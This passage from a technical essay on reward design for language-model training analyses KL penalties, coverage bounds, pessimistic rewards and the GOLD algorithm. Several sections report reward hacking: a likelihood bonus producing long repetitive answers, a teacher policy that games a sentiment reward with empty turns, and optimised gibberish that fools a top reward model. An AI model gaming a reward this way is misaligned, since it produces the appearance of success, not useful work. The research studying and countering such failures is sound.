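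This defends the model as a source of text better than it defends $p_{\text{MLE}}$ as a reward. Average statistics can look right even when one bad output has a probability of one in a thousand, and training on a reward pushes the policy toward the output with the highest reward. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the limit may not be where one expects. As the previous section showed, if the reward is $\log p_{\text{human}}$ and the penalty keeps the policy near an accurate SFT model, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its human probability raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. The table applies this to the 20-choice sentence, in which the writer leaves the page empty once in 10,000 times.

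| Policy | Power | Share of empty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reward | 1 | 0.01% |
| Reward, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | 1% |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3 | 52% |
| Reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 11 | almost 100% |

This table uses the exact distribution, so estimation error cannot explain why the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ writes nothing half the time.

### Adding up or averaging

Part of the problem is that every extra token lowers an output's total log-probability, which can narrowly decide whether a correct translation scores above an empty one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the tokens of a correct English translation had an average log-probability of −0.40 without label smoothing, so a 20-word translation scores about −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With label smoothing, the average fell to −0.51, so the same translation scores −10.2, lower than the empty translation's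 −9.41.

Excluding empty outputs does not remove the preference for brevity. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30–50% as long. A common correction is to divide by the number of tokens $|y|$ and use the average instead:

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{MLE}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

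Averaging made the translations about the right length and raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the roughly half of test sentences where that search was computationally feasible. Ordinary beam search, which looks only approximately for the best sum, scored 37.0.

As a reward, the average has a worse problem. With a sum, an extra token always costs something. With an average, it pays to add any token that is more predictable than the text so far. Few things are more predictable than a phrase that the text has already repeated several times. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the policy then adds 300 tokens of a repeated phrase, each at −0.1:

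| Output | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Answer, 100 tokens | −150 | −1.5 |
| Answer plus repetition, 400 tokens | −180 | −0.45 |

The empty output scores best by the sum and the repetition scores worst, but the average reverses this order. As the policy adds more repetition, the average approaches −0.1, regardless of the original answer's quality.

### Paying a model to be predictable

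In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prompts that combined a request with a rule that a program could check, such as explaining relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. When they rewarded the model only for obeying the rule, its answers obeyed the rule but said very little. They reasoned that the reward was missing a term for how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request without the rule.

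They tried adding that term directly, with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. If an answer got any credit for obeying the rules, it also received a bonus of

$$0.1 \times \exp\big(\ell(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the request without the rule. The probabilities came from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The exponential turns the average back into a typical probability per token, between 0 and 1. The table compares the original model, training on the rules alone and training with the bonus. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated quality from 1 to 10.

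| | Original model | Rules only | Rules plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per token | −1.50 | −5.91 | −0.68 |
| Rated quality | 3.98 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 152 | 1,677 |
| Rules obeyed | 22% | 41% | 37% |

The bonus raised the typical probability of a token, which it rewarded, from 0.22 to 0.51, but quality fell by more than half. The answers became long and repetitive. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and the answers averaged 1,677 tokens, near the limit of 2,048.

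This is close to a test of $p_{\text{MLE}}$ as a reward, but it isn't quite one. The frozen model was a general chat model, and nobody had fitted it to human demonstrations for these requests. The bonus also came on top of the reward for obeying rules, which had already reduced quality to 2.16 by itself, so the experiment cannot blame the whole fall on likelihood. The change in the kind of failure is more telling. Rules alone made the answers shorter and much less likely, while the bonus made them eleven times as long and far more predictable, as the arithmetic of averages suggests. (The runs included a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.001.)

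Yoon and colleagues found likelihood more useful when they set a target range for it instead of maximising it. Before training, they had the original model answer each request once with the rule and once without it, and used the likelihoods of these two answers as a floor and a ceiling. An answer between the two earned a fixed bonus if it obeyed at least one rule. An answer below the floor kept only its reward for obeying rules, and one above the ceiling got nothing. With both limits, quality stayed at 4.01, answers averaged 550 tokens, and the model obeyed 29% of the rules. Removing the ceiling lowered quality to 3.51 and lengthened answers to 780 tokens, while removing the floor lowered quality to 2.16 and shortened answers to 106 tokens.

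This agrees with Meister and colleagues' finding that the best-rated texts were about as probable as an average sample. It also relies on likelihood much less than a reward normally would, because every answer inside the band gets the same bonus, even if some are better than others. The ceiling comes from the model's own answer, so it helps only if the model could already answer the request well. Other methods leave the score uncapped but subtract the log-probability that a baseline model gives to the same text.

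## How much of the output space must the data cover before a reward can be trusted?

A learned reward can be accurate on average over the outputs in its data and still mislead a policy trained on it, because training moves the policy away from those outputs. The reward's errors can grow as the policy moves further away.

Let $d(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an output in the data and $\pi(y\mid x)$ its probability under the new policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

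$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{d(y\mid x)}$$

If $C$ is 1, the policy writes exactly like the data. If $C$ is 50, it produces some output 50 times as often. Now let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward's error on an output, meaning the gap between the learned reward and the true one. Then

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e(y) \;=\; \sum_y d(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{d(y\mid x)}\,e(y) \;\le\; C\sum_y d(y\mid x)\,e(y)$$

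No ratio in the middle expression exceeds $C$, so the average error under the policy is at most $C$ times the average error on the data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this inequality to extend guarantees from old data to new policies.

People end the sentence about the color of the sky with "blue" 60% of the time, "grey" 25%, "black" 14% and "loud" 1%. A reward that is exactly right about the first three but gives "loud" 5 points too many would have an average error of only 0.05 on human writing.

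| Policy | Share of "loud" | $C$ | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of human writing | 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wide model (20% "loud") | 20% | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "loud" | 100% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Always "blue" | 0% | 1.7 | 0.08 | 0 |

The bound is exact for the policies that write "loud" more often than people do, and loose for the one that avoids it. Training on the reward tends to produce the first kind, because it makes high-reward outputs more likely, including overrated ones.

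A fifth ending, "%%zq", which nobody writes, makes $C$ infinite if the policy gives it a probability of even one in a million, because the ratio's denominator is zero. The bound then gives no information, though the reward could still be right about "%%zq". Even if the reward is wrong, an output with that probability adds at most 0.00001 to the average error when rewards lie between 0 and 10. The error can become large if the reward overrates the string and training makes it common.

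The largest ratio is a strict measure, since a single output can determine it. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the ratio over the policy's own outputs, which gives 4.7 for the wide model rather than 20. This average is also infinite for a policy that can write "%%zq".

### Covering every policy or only one

The coefficient depends on the policy, and nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce. To be safe, the data would have to keep $C$ small for every possible policy, which is impossible for text. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of choices leads to a different end. With $V$ tokens and $T$ positions, there are $V^T$ outputs. Their probabilities in the data sum to 1, so at least one output has a probability of $1/V^T$ or less, and a policy that always writes that output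 has a $C$ of at least $V^T$. For the 20-token outputs counted earlier, this lower bound is about $10^{94}$ for any dataset.

Many other problems are easier than text generation because different routes can lead to the same state. A robot can reach a doorway in many ways, and data about the doorway help with all of them. In text, the state includes every token so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Small differences in probability also multiply with each token. If a policy makes each token of an output 1.1 times as likely as it is in the data, a 20-token output becomes 6.7 times as likely, and a 300-token output becomes 2.6 trillion times as likely.

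Data can still help with outputs they do not contain if the reward has a simple structure. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as politeness and length, the data only need to vary enough in those features to determine the weights. Jiang and Xie describe coverage coefficients for this case that can stay finite even when $C$ is infinite. A learned reward can work on new text only because of such structure, but relying on it means assuming that the features are the right ones and that they still mean the same thing for strange text.

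Another approach is pessimism, which means lowering an option's score according to how uncertain that score is. Suppose customers have rated a help desk's three standard replies from 0 to 1. If a reply has $n$ ratings, its true value lies within $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ of their average at least 95% of the time.

| Reply | Ratings | Average | Margin | Average minus margin | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
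| Apology | 100 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Joke | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Instructions | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Choosing the reply with the highest average gives the joke, which four customers happened to enjoy. Choosing the one with the highest value after subtracting the margin gives the instructions. The instructions are only 0.05 worse than the apology, which is the best reply, while the joke is 0.35 worse.

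As long as the margins hold, the instructions are worth at least 0.67, which is more than the apology's lower limit of 0.62. They can therefore be worth at most 0.13 less than the apology, which is the gap between the apology's true value and its lower limit. The uncertainty about the joke doesn't affect this bound. Pessimism therefore needs enough data about one good option (single-policy coverage), while choosing by the average needs enough data about every option (all-policy coverage).

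This is less encouraging for demonstrations than for the help desk, because demonstrations come without ratings. They do cover at least one good policy perfectly, since the people who wrote them have a $C$ of 1 on their own writing.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Without ratings, nobody can measure the reward's error even on the data. The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the demonstrations, in Ng and Russell's sense that no alternative would have scored higher. Here are three members of it for a prompt whose demonstration is "blue":

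| Reward | blue | grey | %%zq |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy that fully maximises either the first or the second reward always writes "blue", but the difference between the rewards matters when a KL penalty keeps the policy short of the maximum. The policy then also writes some of the next-highest-scoring outputs, which include gibberish under the second reward. For a prompt without a demonstration, the data don't constrain the scores, which depend on how the network generalises.

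Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, studied what a fixed set of expert behaviour can establish about the reward. They point out that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for any other is always feasible. They also proved, in what they call "a bitter lesson", that if the learner does not know where the other actions lead, every reward that is certain to be feasible gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. In that case, learning a reward comes close to plain imitation.

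The premise of this result doesn't hold for text, because the state that follows each token is known. A feasible reward could therefore be higher for "seems" than for "is" after "The color of the sky", as long as no complete sentence with "seems" gets a higher total reward than the demonstrated one. This enlarges the set of rewards known to be feasible, but doesn't help choose among them.

Adding demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards, even if no demonstrator is very good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour by no more than a stated amount. The learner discards any reward under which a demonstrator would have fallen short by more than that. A new demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator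 is close enough to optimal and spends enough of its time on actions that no earlier demonstrator had shown.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the best behaviour under the true reward fell short of the maximum under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that fits a single reward by likelihood, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550.

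They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. The five demonstrators were again artificial, and each used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, because it rewarded whatever the demonstrators did often, including their mistakes.

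So a wide range of mediocre demonstrations can partly make up for the lack of an expert. But the method needs a limit on how bad each demonstrator is, and with real people somebody would have to guess that limit. The method also leaves many rewards in the set. Kim and colleagues suggest penalizing rewards that make unseen actions look optimal. This is pessimism again, but it is based on an assumption about unseen actions rather than on measured uncertainty.

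### Ways of staying near the starting point

If the data cannot cover every output the policy might produce, one can limit which outputs it produces. Several methods do this, and each caps how much more often the policy can produce an output than the base model it starts from.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can only return an output that appears among the $n$ draws, and the chance that a given output appears is at most $n$ times its probability in one draw. Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the base model.

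A quantilizer (Taylor, 2016) ranks the base model's outputs by reward and keeps the highest-ranked outputs that make up a fraction $q$ of its probability. It then samples from these in the base model's own proportions. Each kept output becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base model, or ten times as likely when $q = 0.1$.

The KL penalty also limits the ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference model's if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$. As before, the best policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Because no reward is negative, the rescaling cannot raise any probability, so the ratio is at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, as Huang and colleagues also note.

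The next table applies these ceilings to a reward between 0 and 1 with an average error of 0.01 on the base model's outputs.

| Method | Largest ratio | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 10 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 22,026 | none (220, but no error can exceed 1) |

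The ceiling for the KL penalty rises exponentially as $\beta$ falls, so a penalty that seems only somewhat weaker can remove the guarantee altogether. The ceiling does not apply if the reward is a log-likelihood, because log-likelihoods have no lower limit. In the example of the writer who sometimes leaves the page empty, empty outputs became about 5,200 times as common under a penalty with $\beta = 0.5$.

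All these limits are relative to the base model, which only estimates human writing. The earlier model, for example, gave 1% of its probability to a string of gibberish. If the reward ranks that string first, best-of-100 will return it 63% of the time. That is within the limit of 100 times the base model's probability, even though a person would never write the string.

### A short distance from an imitator

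In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) turned this weakness into a general objection to the KL penalty. They start from the fact that KL divergences do not satisfy the triangle inequality. If an imitator performs some act 1% of the time and the human never does, the KL divergence from the human to the imitator is only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from the policy to the human is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something the human never would.

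Cohen and colleagues proved that more training data need not fix this, at least for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For any explanation, there is a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event first happens, and pursues the reward after that. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no earlier data can tell them apart. If the variant takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original's weight.

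A policy that acts out the variant incurs a penalty for that millionth only once. The penalty is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats (the same quantity measured with natural logarithms), however long the behaviour continues. More data rule out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment because real language models are not idealised reasoners. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, an open model that was strong at the time. The reward was a separate sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as the reference model, and the policy had a fixed total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

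With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output empty turns. The student then replied with empty turns too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Because empty turns are short, many of these rewards fit in one conversation. The policy used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which the reference model also assigned high probability to more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

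With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model would do once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even that share of real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference model. This supports the objection but does not settle it, because nobody measured how often real teachers do this. Mixtral learned from collected text, where transcripts with missing turns may be more common than silent teachers. The fault would then lie partly in the data, as with the empty translations in Europarl. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward.

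Average KL per token seems to be a poor measure of safety. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the average fell, but silences did not become rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the human's behavior assigns it. If the true explanation is among them, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the human. The imitator's probabilities would often sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system would ask a person for help. Having to ask for help is a drawback, and nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when it was proposed.

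### Searching for the reward's mistakes

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how a reward model scores text far from its training data. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and had learned from preference comparisons, not demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text that was not language, with no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The table gives the results for 100 prompts, with answers by the language model GPT-5 for comparison.

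| Text | Average score | Share above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.78 | 100% |

The row for random tokens is the most informative because the reward model rated ordinary nonsense correctly, so a spot check of unusual outputs would have found nothing wrong. The errors were rare, but optimisation still found them. In terms of the bound, the average error can be very small on almost any data one might collect, while the policy the search produces has a very large $C$.

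A KL penalty would probably have prevented this particular failure. If a reference model gives each token of the gibberish a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for 100 tokens is 690 nats, far more than the silent teacher's 20. The penalty works best against outputs that are unlikely at every step, and is much weaker against simple, repetitive behaviour that becomes likely once it has started.

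It can also rule out good outputs merely because they are unusual. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore put the caution into the reward itself. They began with an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then repeatedly drew best-of-$n$ outputs, the ones this reward rated highest, and adjusted the reward to make the following quantity small:

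$$\big(\text{average score of best-of-}n\text{ outputs} - \text{average score of reference outputs}\big) + \lambda \times \text{error on the preference data}$$

The first part lowers the score of whatever the search finds. The second stops the reward from marking down everything, since it still has to predict the preferences. Best-of-$n$ summaries chosen with the adjusted reward beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%, though they still lost more often than they won. With the adjusted reward, Xu and colleagues could also train a policy without any KL penalty, and it performed well despite ending up far from the data. So distance from the data is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean the outputs are bad.

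Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much caution to apply if a reward model reports a range of possible scores instead of one number. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose a good answer has a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while gibberish has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the answer scores higher, at 4.9 to 3.5. With $\beta = 10$, the gibberish scores higher, at 7.6 to 5.0. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ to set the KL penalty, so a policy with more freedom to move is trained on a more cautious reward. Two older rules for combining several reward models are extremes of their general formula, which gives the average score when $\beta$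 is very large and the lowest score when it is very small. The paper is purely theoretical.

Such a correction only works if the reported uncertainty is large where the reward is wrong. Several models trained on the same data can share a mistake, and their agreement then makes the wrong reward look reliable. Even a perfect estimate of human likelihood can also rank an empty output above every good sentence. Five accurate models would agree on that ranking, so subtracting their disagreement would change almost nothing. Pang and He's method, GOLD, avoids scoring such outputs by training the policy only on the demonstrations.

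## How does GOLD restrict the reward to the demonstrations?

GOLD stands for "generation by off-policy and offline learning from demonstrations". Pang and He developed it for summarising news, translating, and writing questions about a passage. It uses a policy gradient, as reinforcement learning does, but trains only on demonstrations written by people. This makes it off-policy, meaning that the policy learns from outputs it did not produce. The reward only has to score the demonstrations, so its mistakes on other outputs cannot affect training.

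Pang and He's argument for this starts with on-policy training. A common approach at the time was to sample outputs from the model and score their word overlap with a human reference. They say this removes exposure bias and sometimes finds good outputs outside the references, but that it also suffers from noisy gradient estimates and degenerate solutions.

Exploration helps only if the reward gives good new outputs a high score. Suppose the reference describes the sky as "blue" and the model tries "azure". Word overlap gives "azure" a score of zero, the same as "loud", so the model learns to avoid a good answer. To make exploration worthwhile, a reward would have to be accurate on a vast number of outputs that nobody has demonstrated. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, note that on-policy training after SFT had often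 brought only small gains. Pang and He gave up exploration, so they did not need a reward that was accurate beyond the demonstrations.

### From the policy gradient to weighted demonstrations

The policy gradient multiplies each token's gradient by the score of the whole output. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so one can use the return from that token onwards instead:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{T-t}\,r_T$$

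The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of later rewards. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is an average over the model's outputs, but the available outputs come from people, whose distribution is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. Importance weights correct for the difference. If the model says "blue" 90% of the time and people say it 60% of the time, counting every human "blue" 1.5 times restores the model's share, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Let $\rho_t$ be the model's probability for the token at position $t$ divided by the human probability, which is 1.5 for "blue". For a token in the middle of an output, the weight has to multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to that point:

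$$w_t=\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_t,\qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that this product gives the right gradient on average if the score attached to a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. GOLD's return also depends on later text, because it adds up rewards over the rest of the human output, while the model might have continued differently. This makes the formula slightly inexact even before any deliberate approximation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the exact version in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which also multiplies each future reward by the ratios of the tokens leading up to it.

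### Two approximations

Pang and He found that training with the product was slow to converge and sensitive to its settings. A variance formula from Zhang and colleagues shows why. Suppose that each token's ratio averages 1 with a variance of 0.05, independently of the others. The product then has a variance of $1.05^{20}-1\approx 1.7$ after 20 tokens and about 2.3 million after 300, so a handful of demonstrations can dominate an update. GOLD therefore keeps only the current token's ratio:

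$$w_t\approx\rho_t$$

This weight is much more stable, but it ignores whether the model would have written the text before the token. This matters more the further apart the two policies are. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that per-token weights amount to replacing a product of ratios $1+\delta_t$ with the sum $1+\sum_t\delta_t$. For 20 tokens, if each ratio is 1.01, the product is 1.22 and the sum is 1.20. If each ratio is 1.1, the product is 6.7 and the sum is 3.

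Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a bound on the resulting error. Let $L$ be the objective that per-token weights really improve, which scores the model's choice of each token but takes the text before and after it from the behaviour policy. Then

$$|J-L|\;\le\;2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference in probability that the two policies can give to any set of next tokens at position $t$, and $A_{\max}$ is the most that one token can raise or lower the expected return. If every $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.01, the bound is $0.08A_{\max}$ for 20 tokens and $18A_{\max}$ for 300, which is too loose to be useful.

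Hu and colleagues train models on samples from slightly older versions of themselves, so the two policies start close together. GOLD starts from an SFT model, which should be fairly close to human writing on the demonstrations, but its training is designed to move the model away from that writing.

The second approximation deals with the denominator of $\rho_t$, because nobody knows $\pi_b$. Pang and He replace it with a uniform distribution over the $N$ demonstrations, so that each has a probability of $1/N$. If each prompt has exactly one demonstration, this distribution makes every demonstrated token certain once the prompt is given, and the denominator is 1. With several demonstrations per prompt it would vary, but GOLD treats it as constant anyway. A constant scales every update equally, just as a different learning rate would, so it can be dropped:

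$$w_t\approx\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The weight of a demonstrated token is now simply the probability that the current model gives it.

### Three rewards

Pang and He tried three rewards, shown below with their returns when $\gamma=1$.

| Version | Reward for token $a_t$ | Return from token $t$ onwards |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD-δ | 1 at the end of a demonstration, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| GOLD-p | $\log p_{\text{MLE}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ | $\sum_{t'\ge t}\log p_{\text{MLE}}(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})$ |
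| GOLD-s | $p_{\text{MLE}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ | $\sum_{t'\ge t}p_{\text{MLE}}(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})$ |

The first reward treats all demonstrations as equally good. It would be far too sparse for on-policy training, but here every training output is a demonstration and receives the full reward. The other two rewards use a frozen SFT model to rank the demonstrations, and only GOLD-s gives partial credit.

Estimated human likelihood can fail in many ways, but Pang and He argue that $p_{\text{MLE}}$ is a reasonable estimate on the text it was fitted to. *An Understanding of Learning from Demonstrations for Neural Text Generation* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that they use it "restricted only to the demonstrations".

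The SFT loss explains the difference. A large underestimate on a demonstration raises the loss, so training corrects it, while errors on other outputs barely affect the loss. In the earlier example, where the model gave some probability to gibberish, its estimate for each demonstration was only 1% too low. A reward that scores only demonstrations has that small error and avoids the far larger one on the gibberish.

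The estimate is still imperfect with this restriction. An SFT model that has memorised its demonstrations gives nearly every token in them a probability close to 1, so its ranking carries little information.

### The rest of the algorithm

For each demonstrated token, the full update is

$$\max\big(u,\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

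Training starts from an SFT model because a randomly initialised model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would give each token a probability of around 0.00002. The weights would then be tiny and useless for deciding which tokens to emphasise.

The weights come from $\tilde\pi$, a frozen copy of the policy that GOLD periodically replaces with the current one. Gradients do not pass through $\tilde\pi$, so between replacements, training is SFT with a fixed weight on each token. After each replacement, tokens that have become more probable get larger weights, which raises their probability further.

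The lower bound $u$ stops weights from falling close to zero. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) compared GOLD with their own method in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, and of the three bounds they tried, 0.2 worked best for translation. Very small probabilities also cause a problem in GOLD-p because it takes their logarithm. One token with an estimated probability of 0.0001 contributes −9.2 to the return. A lower bound of 0.1 on the estimate would limit that contribution to −2.3.

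The baseline $b$ has a larger effect here than in ordinary policy-gradient training. When outputs come from the policy itself, a constant baseline cancels out on average, because raising some tokens' probabilities must lower others'. GOLD updates only demonstrated tokens, so the baseline doesn't cancel out, and changing it changes what the model learns. GOLD-p's returns are all negative, so without a baseline, training would make the demonstrations less probable. A sufficiently low baseline makes all the weights positive, but the lower it is, the less the differences between returns matter.

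Finally, GOLD counts rewards only up to five steps ahead. Without this limit, the return of the first token in a 100-token summary would add up 100 rewards and that of the last token only one, so the weights would depend heavily on position. With the limit, most tokens' returns include the same number of rewards.

### One demonstration by hand

For example, the SFT model might give the three tokens of the demonstration "is slate grey" probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6 after the prompt "The color of the sky". The GOLD policy starts as a copy of this model, so these probabilities are initially both the weights and the estimated human likelihoods. The table leaves out the lower bounds and discounting.

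| Multiplier on the log-probability gradient | is | slate | grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GOLD-δ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| GOLD-s | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| GOLD-p, $b=-5$ | 1.25 | 0.07 | 2.69 |

For "is", the GOLD-s return is 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.6 = 1.55, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.9 gives 1.40. For "slate", the return is 0.65 and the weight is 0.05, so the model learns very little from the word. This is useful if "slate" is a typing mistake, but not if it is a well-chosen adjective. A lower bound of 0.1 on the weight would double the word's influence.

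In GOLD-p, "grey" gets the largest multiplier partly because it comes last, so no later log-probabilities lower its return. The five-step limit doesn't reduce this advantage in an output this short.

The size of each update depends on the gradient of the log-probability as well as the multiplier, and this gradient is larger for unlikely tokens. A language model first computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. Raising the raw score of a token with probability $p$ increases its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$. SFT therefore pushes up the scores of the three tokens with strengths of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.40. With GOLD-δ, the strengths are $p(1-p)$, or 0.09, 0.05 and 0.24. The strongest push under SFT is on "slate", while under GOLD-δ it is on "grey", which already has a probability of 0.60.

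This follows from the same identity that makes the policy gradient work:

$$\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

Ji and colleagues write the SFT gradient in the middle form, without the factor in front, to show that an improbable demonstration can cause a very large update. GOLD's weight removes the division by probability. When the weighting policy is up to date and the lower bound does not apply, GOLD-δ raises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas SFT raises the sum of their logarithms. The sum of probabilities is the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it guessed each one after seeing the human text before it. Failing completely on "slate" lowers that sum by at most one out of a possible three, but can lower the sum of logarithms without limit.

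### What the missing denominator does

ICLR Blog Track points out that the effect of assuming a uniform distribution on the gradient is uncertain. For outputs of a single token, the same identity gives an answer. Suppose many people complete the sentence about the sky, so that each ending appears in the data with frequency $p_{\text{human}}(a)$. With exact importance weights, this frequency cancels against the denominator. With GOLD's weights it stays:

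$$\sum_a p_{\text{human}}(a)\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\hat Q(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\big[p_{\text{human}}(a)\,\hat Q(a)\big]$$

Here $\hat Q$ is a fixed score for each ending. The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient for the reward in square brackets. Even if $\hat Q$ is 1 for every ending, as in GOLD-δ, the model trains as though the reward were human likelihood, because common endings appear more often in the demonstrations. The reward for "blue" is 2.4 times the reward for "grey", and the best policy always writes "blue". With GOLD-s and an accurate SFT model, the effective reward is $p_{\text{human}}^2$, and the ratio rises to 5.8.

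So the uniform assumption also builds a preference for common answers into the training, even in the version whose stated reward has none. This preference fits Pang and He's aim of high precision, and the slides for their talk describe GOLD as an alternative to "distribution matching".

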